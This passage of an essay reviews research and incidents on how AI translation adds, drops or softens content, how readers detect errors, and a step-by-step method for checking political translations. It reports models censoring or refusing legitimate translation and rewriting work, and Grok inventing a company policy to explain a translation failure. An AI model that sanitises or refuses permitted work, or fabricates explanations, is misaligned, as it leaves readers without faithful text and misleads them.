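*Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, by researchers at Alibaba and Tianjin University, reports the worst figures on invented content. Of the 17 models they tested, most failed on 33% to 58% of the texts, and a small ByteDance model failed on 84%.

These rates overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because every text in the test had already caused a model to fail. The researchers had four models translate about four million English texts, which gave some 16 million translations. Three other models looked for failures, linguists checked them, and the source texts of the confirmed failures became the test.

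About one in 3,000 of the original translations was a confirmed failure. The true rate is probably higher, since the automatic judges will have missed some failures. In the unsifted material, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose with length beyond that.

The test also counts failures other than added facts, namely untranslated text, text in the wrong language and endless repetition, but it doesn't count omissions. Among the failures that went into the test, 69% of GPT-4o-mini's were in the wrong language, which most readers would notice at once, and 69% of Qwen3-Max's were additions. In one addition, someone who "got" a television box in the English text bought it on Tmall, Alibaba's own shopping site, in the Chinese translation.

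*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) also reported a low hallucination rate, 0.127%, for a language model built for translation. The rate for NLLB, an older dedicated translation system, was 1.73%. Further training lowered the language model's rate to 0.005%.

Models can invent content when they translate languages with little training text. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) reports that human reviewers found invented or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of translations between Bangla and Sylheti, which is spoken in north-eastern Bangladesh. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that invention was common in Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, and that some of the invented text was racist, violent or misleading. A foreign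 official who reads such a translation could attribute a call to violence to someone who never made one.

Sometimes a model does not translate the text it is given. In *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, instead replied to the source text, elaborated on it or continued it. A model that does this might replace a politician's rhetorical question with an answer, presented as part of the speech.

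Additions of a word or two are the hardest to detect. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, cite an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation names North Korea, which the English doesn't. The speaker may well have meant North Korea, but if the speech was about Iran, the translation attributes the threat to the wrong country. Vasileva and Sim's best detector found 17 of 22 such additions in a set of Italian translations, but also raised 59 false alarms. In three of those, the model had helpfully spelled something out for Italian readers.

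### Whether insults survive

Before language models became the main tools for translation, developers expected a translation system to keep insults. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's NLLB, says a system should translate toxic language adequately and add none of its own. Developers have tested whether systems add toxicity more than whether they translate it adequately. For *Omnilingual MT* (2026), Meta checked translations in 207 languages for added toxicity and concluded that the systems reliably preserved the source's level of toxicity. But the test sentences were all harmless, so the check couldn't show whether a system tones down abuse.

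Other researchers also expect machine translation to tone down offensive language. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) lists "censor", meaning to replace an insult with a milder word, among the things machines can be expected to do to social media posts. None of the guidelines for human translators that it reviews mention censoring. The prompt in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) tells the model to preserve rudeness. Neither paper reports how often models tone down what they translate.

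Evidence from rewriting suggests that some models omit more than others. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) tested how models polish messages in the same language. Llama 3.1 8B removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and Qwen3 14B from 26%. Llama also declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in a set chosen for toxicity, mainly the most hostile ones. These rates should be lower in translation, because a request to translate doesn't invite a model to clean up the language as a request to polish does.

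Skórski's Polish translations, made with instructions to keep the tone, fit that expectation. Claude translated "Wtf" with an equally strong Polish swear word, and it once made the neutral "sleeping with her" cruder. The study's 3.9% figure for minor problems is still the closest available figure to a rate for toned-down political posts.

### Whether some political content suffers more

Nobody seems to have measured whether omissions and refusals in translation affect one political side more than the other. The most direct claim is Leetaru's list of blocked topics, which includes no numbers.

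Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied refusals and omissions in models' answers rather than translations. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, they asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. They distinguish "hard censorship", where a model refuses, from "soft censorship", where it answers but leaves out or plays down something important. Refusals made up 3.3% of 156,486 responses. Both kinds of censorship were mostly tailored to the developer's home audience, and a model typically showed one or the other.

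Noels and colleagues studied answers rather than translations, but the distinction is even easier to apply to translations. For answers, the researchers had to decide what a model should have mentioned, and they used whatever most of the other models mentioned. A translation can be checked against its source text.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested a task closer to translation by asking nine models to rewrite hate speech without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. If the same holds for translation, a reader would be more likely to get a refusal when translating a party's statements about immigrants than its insults about, say, people's looks.

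A filter could also produce slant while applying the same rules to every party. For example, a defence ministry might write that its forces "neutralised" a group of militants, while a survivor describes what the soldiers did to her brother. A filter is more likely to block the survivor's account because it contains the violent words. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to collect official statements and victims' accounts of the same events and count the passages missing from the translations of each.

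## Who notices a slanted translation

To find a shift, someone has to see both versions of a text, understand both languages and have a reason to compare them. People who depend on a translation usually can't do this because they can't read the original. They can only judge how the translation reads, and a language model's output is fluent whether or not it is accurate.

### How well readers detect errors

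Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors read four short Spanish messages from an invented woman who had lost something in the museum, each with an English translation. They rated each translation and then chose which of two photographs showed the place it described. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which led people away from the photograph of a floor and towards the one showing sticky notes.

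The 36 visitors who knew Spanish well detected every kind of error. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings. The 63 who knew none didn't rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the English was odd, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase". Visitors were about equally confident in their choice of photograph whether the translation was right or wrong.

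With only 63 people divided among three kinds of error, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to spot mistakes. Xiao and colleagues found that people without Spanish mostly said they relied on the English because they had no way to check it and nothing else to go on, not because they assumed it was correct. After they lost a point because of an error, more of them tried comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help people who couldn't read Spanish.

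Awkward wording also damages trust too much compared with wrong meaning. The museum visitors were slightly less willing to use the tool again after clumsy English (2.81 on a five-point scale) than after a wrong meaning that hadn't affected their choice (3.00). Carpuat and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same pattern, and note that wrong meanings can mislead people more. A translation that softens an accusation is usually in good English, so readers see no reason to trust it less.

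Someone who has their own text translated into a language they can't read is in a similar position. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to send to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were good enough, and the rest needed a bilingual check first. People were better at approving the good ones than at catching the bad ones. Even with the most effective of four kinds of automatic help, they decided correctly only 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

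Readers often can't tell that a machine made the translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers of single excerpts from novels correctly identified the translator as human or machine in 34 of 60 cases, which is no better than chance. When they compared two versions, in 28 of 30 cases they believed the one they preferred was the human translation, though eleven times it was the machine's.

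Seeing the original next to the translation helps readers less than one might expect. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed the language barrier by showing 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, English texts side by side with versions they said a tool had translated into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared these versions in advance. Some participants saw an easy-to-read ChatGPT-4 paraphrase, and others saw the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored missing or simplified content.

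For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the two versions got nearly the same rating, even though the easy version kept far less of the original. The words it shared with the original made up 14% of all the content words in the two texts, compared with 45% for the more faithful version.

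Some participants may have noticed the losses and still preferred the easier text, since they were asked about overall quality. The experiment also used only two texts of each kind, and the people who saw the faithful versions took part at a different time from those who saw the easy ones. Still, these readers knew the source language perfectly, and someone with rusty Spanish would have a harder time comparing a long speech with its English translation.

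People often test translation tools on texts that reveal little about slant. When the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu added built-in translation, many users tried it on codes and strings of symbols whose meaning they already knew, according to *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026). They could easily check the answers, and many came away impressed. But a tool that passes such tests can still tone down an angry speech.

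### Whether changed wording changes opinions

Wording can affect opinions. The US General Social Survey has long asked some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor", and far more people say yes to the second. But nobody appears to have given some readers a faithful translation of a speech and others a softened one, then measured whether their opinions differed.

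The closest experiments concern other kinds of AI text. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary. People who saw a summary ended up closer to its position in their attitudes and in the policies they supported. However, the summaries were openly favourable or unfavourable, which is a much bigger difference than translating a word as "killed" instead of "murdered".

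*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested subtler changes by having AI systems retell, in a long chain, a text with arguments for and against letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Readers of the original rated it 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, while readers of the final version rated it 4.46, although the arguments were still the same. Readers of the final version also gave more weight to safety (4.43, compared with 4.00) but the same weight to free speech. A foreign news story might go through only two or three models before reaching a reader, so the effect would probably be much smaller.

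According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), these browsers' summaries of news articles are less politically biased and less negative than the articles. Some readers would welcome that, but they can also use an article's tone to judge how urgent a matter is. Whether the calmer summaries change their views is still untested.

Slanted translations probably move opinions a little, especially on subjects a reader knows only through translations, but the size of the effect is unknown.

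### Cases that somebody caught

| Case | What the translation did | Who noticed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Israel, October 2017 | Turned "good morning" into "attack them" | Police, while questioning the author | Hours after arresting him |
| NHK subtitles, February 2025 | Gave the Senkaku Islands their Chinese name | An NHK employee | The same day |
| Instagram, India, July 2025 | Announced the death of a politician who was mourning someone else | The politician's office | By the next day |
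| Grok on X, January 2026 | Added claims about "anti-India campaigns" to a friendly greeting | Users of X | Within about a day |
| Google Translate, April 2026 | Replaced the Korean name Dokdo with the Japanese Takeshima | People in South Korea | Unclear |

The Facebook case did the most direct harm. A Palestinian building worker in the West Bank had posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned with an Arabic greeting. Facebook translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police had people who could have checked the greeting in a few seconds, but the translation must have looked plausible because attackers had used bulldozers in Jerusalem before.

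Similar errors can affect people whose posts nobody checks. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, ran Arabic tweets about mental health through Google Translate, which Twitter used at the time. Google Translate consistently turned an expression meaning "I want to die and be released" into "I want to die and kill you". It also confused a Gulf Arabic word for "want" with "father", so that "I want to commit suicide" became a statement about the writer's father. Using a classifier and a bilingual annotator, the researchers found about 800 errors this serious, all in fluent English.

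NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ran Chinese subtitles on an English-language report about a Japan-United States summit. According to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), the subtitles included the phrase "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", which uses China's name for the islands but places them in Japan. NHK blamed the Google system that made the subtitles and ended the service in all nine languages that day. Its president called the translations unstable and said NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

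Diaoyu is the everyday Chinese name, so the system probably chose the most common word. But the Japanese name can also be written in Chinese, and a Japanese broadcaster would want that one. The service had been running since 2020, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK Terminates AI Translation Service After Geopolitical Naming Error*, and the islands had probably come up before. The quick reaction in February 2025 therefore doesn't prove that the Chinese name had never appeared before.

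Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* reports that Instagram's English version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". The day after the post, his office asked Meta, Instagram's owner, in writing to suspend automatic translation from Kannada. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) covers Meta's apology, which came a day later. But the day after the apology, the translation still described the dead actress as paying "his last respects". The error was random and had no political direction, and the broken English was itself a sign that the translation was faulty.

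Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, made a more inflammatory error when translating a post by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Modi had greeted the president of the Maldives in Dhivehi, the Maldivian language. Grok's translation described the Maldivian government as taking part in "anti-India campaigns" and leading the protests. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* prints both versions, which have almost nothing in common except a mention of a 77th national day. Singh (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Wrongly Translates PM Modi's Maldives Post, Mentions Anti-India Campaigns*, adds that the translation was soon replaced but screenshots of the first one kept spreading.

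The two news outlets disagree on what Modi wrote. In NDTV's version, he wishes a happy future to the people of the Maldives, and in Singh's, to the people of India. Few journalists in India read Dhivehi, and neither article gives the source of its translation. Readers could see that Grok's version was absurd, but a correction can also contain errors.

The evidence on who noticed the Dokdo translation is thin. OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* is a short machine-written summary that describes a public outcry but not who first noticed. It also reports that Google Translate turned kimchi into "paochai", a Chinese dish. The summary leaves out the target language, which affects whether "Takeshima" was an error. Takeshima is the ordinary name in Japanese, so it would have been hard to avoid in a Japanese translation, but an English translation could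 have used "Dokdo".

Canada's federal government should be one of the best places to catch translation errors, since many of its employees read both English and French. In June 2026, it made its own AI translation tool available across the public service after a trial in seven departments and agencies (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). By early November, MobileSyrup had reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months (*The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes*, 2026). To tell whether the translations are slanted, someone would also have to check which side the errors favour.

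The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes GCtranslate the default for AI-assisted translation on supported government devices. Fewer professionals will probably be available to check its output. The federal Translation Bureau plans to cut 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave, according to Morrison (2026), in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*. If no translator reviews a routine memo, only a colleague who happens to read both versions could catch a softened sentence.

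### Translation that readers didn't ask for

Until recently, X users had to press a button to translate a post in a foreign language. Social Media Today reports that X began replacing Google Translate with Grok in June 2025. Many users disliked the new translations, partly because they appeared in place of the original text instead of below it.

X started translating posts automatically for users in the United States in late March 2026 and for users worldwide on 7 April (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* says that users in Japan also had the feature from late March. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the translations had improved substantially and that anyone who preferred the original could turn them off. At first, though, users could turn them off only one language at a time, according to PiunikaWeb.

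Automatic translation was not new. Meta said in 2022 that its NLLB system would support 25 billion translations a day on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. *Automated Misinformation* cites this figure when discussing mistranslated news feeds. But many politicians and journalists post on X, and its users were used to choosing whether to translate a post.

When readers had to press a button to translate a post, they were reminded that they were about to read a machine's version. Unseen Japan argues that many readers now see a post in their own language and assume the author wrote every word. Siddaramaiah's office had made the same complaint about Meta. Posts still have a label and a link to the original, but readers have to notice the label and tap the link.

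The change could also make errors harder to catch. A person who reads both Japanese and English but hasn't told X so may now see only the English version of a Japanese post, and won't compare it with the original unless something looks wrong. People who post in Japanese mostly see their own posts in the original, so they may not know what foreign readers are seeing until they get angry replies.

On the other hand, far more people see each translation. A Japanese manga artist's story about meeting American soldiers in a restaurant got about 24 million views, and former soldiers replied with their own memories. In an audience that size, someone would almost certainly notice a serious error. In July, the novelist Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained that X displays things the author never wrote, and got around 84,000 likes. In one widely shared example, X replaced the title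 of a visual novel with the name of a different series, an error any fan could spot.

### A false alarm about Hebrew

In November 2025, a rumour spread that X had stopped translating Hebrew. An account called "Red Pill Media" screenshotted an error message saying that Hebrew was not supported and shared it, claiming that X was reacting to calls for genocide by Jewish users. When someone asked Grok, it replied that X had disabled Hebrew translation because it often spread inflammatory content to a global audience. Many people took this as confirmation from the company. People disagreed about whether X was suppressing hate speech or hiding it from those who might criticise Israel.

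The Forward's *Grok said Hebrew translation was disabled on X — but it's not* reports that the error message came from Apple's translation tool on the iPhone, not from X. The post in the screenshot advertised a pop song and listed its composers and band members. Its mixture of Hebrew and Latin letters may have confused the tool, and Grok's explanation probably came from users' own theories.

Al-bab's *How X got into a muddle over 'inflammatory' posts in Hebrew* conflicts with this. According to al-bab, a website about the Arab world, X spent several days translating some Hebrew posts and blocking translation of others, apparently because a filter had classified them as inflammatory, and then dropped the scheme. Users found harmless posts that X wouldn't translate, but the claim that the blocking was a policy came from Grok, and X never commented.

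The Forward's version is more convincing because it identifies where the error message came from, and a fault in a phone's translator would also explain why harmless posts failed. A chatbot has no special access to its owner's decisions, and Grok will give a reason for a policy whether or not it exists. When al-bab asked for an example of a post that sounded too violent in English, Grok gave a sports fan's boast of having "slaughtered" the other team, which is just as harmless in English.

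The suspicion was plausible, because safety filters do block translations, and to the reader a blocked translation looks much like a software fault. The people who shared the rumour could have tested it in a few minutes by translating the same post on a different phone, then trying both angry and dull Hebrew posts, but few of them seem to have done so.

### What bystanders catch and what they miss

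Most people who caught these errors didn't need to compare two texts closely. A Japanese broadcaster's subtitles used China's name for the islands, a living politician was described as dead, and a prime minister's greeting read like an attack. Anyone who knew a little about the subject could see something was wrong. Disputed names and reversed meanings are the easiest shifts to notice because they look strange even without the original text.

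The size of the audience matters too. Suppose one reader in 10,000 knows both languages, looks at both versions and would speak up about a glaring error. A post with a million readers would have about a hundred such people, while a post with 500 readers would have only about a 5% chance of having even one (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). If only one in a hundred of these people would object to "killed" in place of "murdered", even the post with a million readers would have just one critic on average, and other users would probably tell that person not to fuss over a single word.

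Politicians also have more reason to complain when a translation turns a greeting into an insult than when it turns a threat into mild criticism, since they may be happy to look moderate abroad. They want the insult corrected at once, and Siddaramaiah had staff who could write to Meta. The people a politician threatened have the most reason to object to a softened translation, but they may never see it. Public scandals therefore probably overrepresent translations that made a text harsher, as in the Facebook and Grok cases, and are poor evidence of how often models soften one.

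Some institutions can assign someone to check translations. A newsroom, for example, can ask a bilingual colleague, while an asylum applicant may have to find an error personally before it counts against them. Readers of ordinary political news have to rely on strangers, who see one post at a time. A single softened sentence looks like a translator's choice, so these strangers would notice a slant only if they counted such sentences for both sides, which hardly anyone does voluntarily.

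## Translating and checking a single political text

Someone who needs to know what a foreign speech says can't count on strangers to notice where a translation shifts its meaning, but can make shifts easier to find by following the eight steps below. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on medical, religious or literary texts, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on political speeches.

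An invented paragraph from an opposition speech will go through every step. Suppose a system produces the translation in the last column.

| | Spanish | Faithful English | Machine's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | El domingo la policía del régimen asesinó a once manifestantes. | On Sunday the regime's police murdered eleven demonstrators. | On Sunday the regime's police killed eleven demonstrators. |
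| 2 | El ministro, que dio la orden por teléfono, sigue en su despacho. | The minister, who gave the order by phone, is still in his office. | The minister is still in his office. |
| 3 | Las madres de los desaparecidos llevan nueve días preguntando por sus hijos. | The mothers of the disappeared have been asking about their children for nine days. | The mothers of the missing have been asking about their children for nine days. |
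| 4 | Si el ministro no da la cara, iremos a buscarlo. | If the minister does not come forward, we will go and find him. | If the minister does not come forward, we will go and find him. |

The first sentence softens an accusation, and the second drops a clause. The third changes a label by translating *desaparecidos* as "the missing", which could include people such as lost hikers. In Latin American politics, the word often means people whom the state has abducted, and the English term for them is "the disappeared". The fourth has no clear fault, but *iremos a buscarlo* can be either a promise to fetch the minister or a threat to come after him.

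### Step 1: Choose a system

The first thing to check is how well systems handle the source language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English. With well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Russian, 97% of Gemini 3 Flash's texts came back with a passing score. With chains that included languages such as Amharic and Guarani, 59% did, and the next best model's figure was 32%. The gap between languages is more informative than the percentages, because a chain of translations is a much harsher test than a single one.

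Whether a model reasons before answering probably isn't worth worrying about. Skorobogat and colleagues also warn that models which do so often do worse on informal language, but in their results, reasoning lowered the score for informal text in four models and raised it in three. For a speech full of violence, a model trained specifically to translate may be better, since the one in *Translate, then Detect* refused less often than a general chatbot.

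### Step 2: State the standard

Typing only "translate this" leaves the model to decide whether the reader wants a faithful text or a pleasant one. A better instruction might read:

> Translate this part of a speech into English for a reader who needs to know exactly what the speaker said. Keep insults, threats, accusations and hedges as strong as they are in the original. Keep names and political labels. Don't omit or add anything. If a word has two plausible translations that differ in force or politics, give the original word and both translations in brackets. If you can't translate something, say so at that point in the text.

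Without the request for brackets, a model has to pick one meaning of *iremos a buscarlo*, and the reader never learns that there was a choice. If the model complies with the last sentence, it openly refuses to translate a passage instead of leaving it out without notice.

Some evidence suggests that such instructions work. When Skorobogat and colleagues told models to translate faithfully, the models reproduced awkward phrasing, and Skórski's Polish translations kept most of the rudeness in tweets. But Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues found that models follow a stated standard unevenly. Instructions also can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

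Including sample translations in the prompt can also help. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* says that most translation models either sanitise toxic text or mistranslate its slang. To avoid this, the paper used examples drawn from 20 sentences, half of them harmful, whose translations people had checked in three rounds. Someone who doesn't know Spanish can't write such examples, but may find some in a published bilingual edition of an earlier speech.

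### Step 3: List the loaded terms

It helps to make this list before reading any translation, because fluent English makes its wording seem like the only option. One way is to ask a model other than the translator to list every word in the source that an opponent of the speaker would refuse to use, with its literal meaning, and then to look each word up in a dictionary. For the example, the list might include *régimen* ("regime", not "government") and *asesinar* ("murder", not "kill").

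The reader can include the list in the instruction, then search the translation for each term. Here the search would find "regime" in the first sentence but no "murdered", which shows that the translation softened the word. The search would miss the changed label for *desaparecidos* if the reader had left that word off the list because the dictionary gave "missing" as its first meaning and it looked harmless.

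When a listed term is missing from the translation, the passage should be checked before it is changed. In a speech about an earthquake, for example, "the missing" would be the right translation of *los desaparecidos*. It is unknown how much a term list improves political translations, but it could help prevent avoidable changes like those Levit and colleagues found in ChatGPT-4's translations between Hebrew and English.

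### Step 4: Translate in short passages

Models omit more in long texts, and the gaps are also harder to find. Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested got sharply worse with pieces of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and at 4,000 EuroLLM summarised the text instead of translating it. The exception was Qwen2.5 72B, which improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens, presumably because it had more context.

Very short pieces also cause problems, since a single sentence may not show who "he" is. Translating a few hundred words at a time is a reasonable compromise, with the preceding passage included only for context. It also helps to number the source sentences and tell the model to keep the numbers.

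Automatic checking is also more reliable on short passages. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* tested whether GPT-5.4 mini could match each word of a text with its translation. On single sentences, its error rate ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, depending on the languages. On whole documents, it was above 0.93 for all six language pairs, close to total failure. So asking a model whether anything is missing from the translation of an entire speech is unlikely to give a trustworthy answer.

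### Step 5: Count and align

A reader can find untranslated sentences by putting each numbered source sentence next to its translation and looking for gaps. Even someone who knows no Spanish can check that names, dates and figures appear on both sides. *XHotpotQA* (2026) gives a useful checklist from the translation of test questions. Besides names and numbers, it includes the direction of comparisons, the number and order of sentences, and whether a yes has become a no.

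Comparing lengths is quick but catches only large gaps. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* flags a translation for inspection if its length is less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times that of the source. The Spanish paragraph in the example has 44 words and the machine translation has 42, a ratio of 0.95, so it passes despite the dropped clause.

Counting words sentence by sentence is more sensitive. The second sentence goes from 12 words to 7, a ratio of 0.58, and a reader who then checks the Spanish will find a phrase between two commas that has no counterpart in the English. The fourth sentence's ratio of 1.3 is a false alarm, because English needs separate words for "we", "will" and "him" where Spanish uses endings. Neither the softening nor the changed label affects the count.

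For long texts, Wang and colleagues built a program, SEGALE, that splits the source and its translation into sentences, pairs those with similar meanings and reports any without a match. When they deleted a tenth of the sentences from translations, it reported 5.8% as unmatched, so it missed many of the gaps. In intact translations, it wrongly reported only 0.7%. It would probably miss a clause left out of a sentence that still has a match.

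### Step 6: Compare a second system

One check is to have a system from a different developer translate the same passage without showing it the first translation. If it writes "murdered" in the first sentence, includes the minister's phone call in the second, and writes "the missing" in the third, comparing the two translations exposes two of the three faults but not the other.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) measured how useful such disagreement is for finding errors. Three models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. Reviewing the 20% of translations that differed most from the other two models' versions would have found an estimated 41% of the major errors, about twice as many as reviewing a random 20%, but would have missed more than half.

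Differences between two models' translations show a reader which passages to check, but matching translations are only weak evidence that either is right. If both models learned from the same English-language news, they have learned the same habits of wording. For example, if each model softens 10 accusations in 100 and their choices are independent, the second will soften only about one of the same ten as the first, and comparing the translations will reveal the other nine. If both soften six of the same accusations, the comparison will reveal only four of the first model's ten.

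Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one collection of tests, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

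These were multiple-choice tests, and a translation can go wrong in many more ways than a question with four options. But a loaded term has only a few likely alternatives, so two models that avoid "murdered" will probably both write "killed". Choosing a second developer from another country may help with disputes between those countries, given what Bladon and Bent found about models favouring their developer's side, but the two models' training data will still include much of the same web text.

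### Step 7: Put the same questions to both texts

A reader can write a few questions about the passage and ask a model to answer them in English from the Spanish alone, then ask the same questions in a new conversation and have it answer from the translation alone.

| Question | Answer from the Spanish | Answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many demonstrators died? | Eleven | Eleven |
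| Who gave the police their order? | The minister, by phone | The text doesn't say |
| Does the speaker accuse the police of a crime? | Yes, murder | Not explicitly |
| Whose mothers are asking questions? | Those of the missing | Those of the missing |

The second question reveals the dropped clause, and the third reveals the softening. The fourth fails because the model has to translate *desaparecidos* into English to answer, and it translates the word the same way as before.

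*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) automates a similar check for English texts translated into other languages. The program extracts facts from the source and writes questions about them. It then answers each question once from the source and once from a back-translation, and compares the answers. On medical texts with real translation errors, the best version correctly accepted or rejected 75.75% of translations, compared with 68.85% for a score based on the similarity between source and back-translation, and 63.77% for xCOMET, a trained quality score used here without a reference translation.

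AskQE's lead is less impressive than it looks. A cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, was right 74.19% of the time. Because AskQE used an average of only 3.4 questions per text, that rule must have accepted most translations, so accepting all of them might have scored almost as well.

*AskQE* also reports trouble detecting changes in the intensity of an adjective or adverb, such as "small" becoming "very small", so the method can miss softened language. Part of the reason may be that its questions about COVID-19 texts were mostly about quantities, definitions, causes and procedures, and fewer than 1% asked for a judgement. A person checking a speech should therefore add their own questions about what the speaker accuses people of, demands, threatens and admits to being unsure about.

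Whole paragraphs are harder to check. In *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues tested a question-based method called TREQA on fiction translated into English. For each pair of translations, it had to pick the one that experts preferred. Without a human reference translation, it was right at best 57.8% of the time on the main set of 180 pairs, compared with 55.6% for xCOMET and 50% for guessing. Some of its questions repeated an error from the translation, as "How long have the mothers of the missing been asking?" would here. The models also tended to copy answers from whichever translation they saw first, which is a good reason to keep the two conversations separate.

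Questions still seem to help people more than a verdict does. In their experiment with COVID-19 guidance, Ki and colleagues found that people did best with a table of questions and answers. People given the table abandoned a correct decision for a wrong one in 7.8% of cases, compared with 13.3% for those given a model's written explanation. Highlighting suspected errors in the Spanish text brought no significant improvement, understandably, since the participants couldn't read it.

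### What back-translation can hide

Back-translation, which means translating the translation back into the original language, is the check most people think of first. It works best for someone translating out of their own language, because they can read the result. Someone who reads a Spanish speech in English because they don't know Spanish gets a second Spanish text they can't read. They can still compare the two Spanish texts letter by letter, or have a program mark the differences, but this can flag a good translation or miss a faulty one.

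| Original | English | Back in Spanish | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *asesinó* | killed | *mató* | A difference, which exposes the softening |
| *asesinó* | killed | *asesinó* | No difference, although the English is softer |
| *los desaparecidos* | the missing | *los desaparecidos* | No difference, although the label has changed |
| *da la cara* | gives the face | *da la cara* | No difference, although the English is nonsense |
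| *asesinó* | murdered | *mató* | A difference, although the English is right |

In the second row, the model softens the accusation when translating into English and restores it when translating back into Spanish. This can happen if Spanish texts about police shooting demonstrators mostly use *asesinó*, so the model chooses the common wording. It is even more likely if the original is still in the conversation, because the model can copy it. In the third row, English has lost a distinction and Spanish has one word for both meanings. In the fourth row, the model makes the same error twice. *Dar la cara* means to face up to something, but a model that translates the idiom word for word in both directions returns the original phrase.

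These problems with back-translation have long been known. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which reviews the evidence, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" produced a perfect back-translation. It also describes a study of 52 users in which back-translation raised people's confidence but not the quality of their translations. However, physicians who used back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than those who relied on quality estimation.

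Recent support for the method mostly concerns whole systems. Skorobogat and colleagues found that round-trip scores put six models in almost the same order as users of a public comparison site did (a correlation of 0.94). But *INVAR-Agri* reports that even when round-trip scores agree well with human ratings of systems, they agree only weakly with ratings of single sentences, which are all that a reader checking one speech has to score.

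Back-translation is safer in a new conversation, with a different system, and with an instruction to translate only the text provided. Metzger took such precautions, telling GPT-5.5 not to reconstruct the unseen source, and still found that back-translation added only secondary information about errors. A difference between the back-translation and the source is worth checking, but a perfect match is only weak evidence that the translation is accurate.

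### Scores and model judges

Quality estimation means predicting how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference translation. The prediction can come from a trained metric such as xCOMET or from a language model asked to judge the translation. Quality estimation is useful for deciding what to check first.

Models detect obvious translation errors better than subtle ones. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked models whether German translations of English sentences contained a critical error, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a set in which many errors were artificial, but only 0.33 on an older set with subtler changes in meaning. The best model on the older set scored 0.51 after training on about 170,000 labelled examples. Models newer than GPT-4o may do better, but political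 softening resembles the subtler kind of error.

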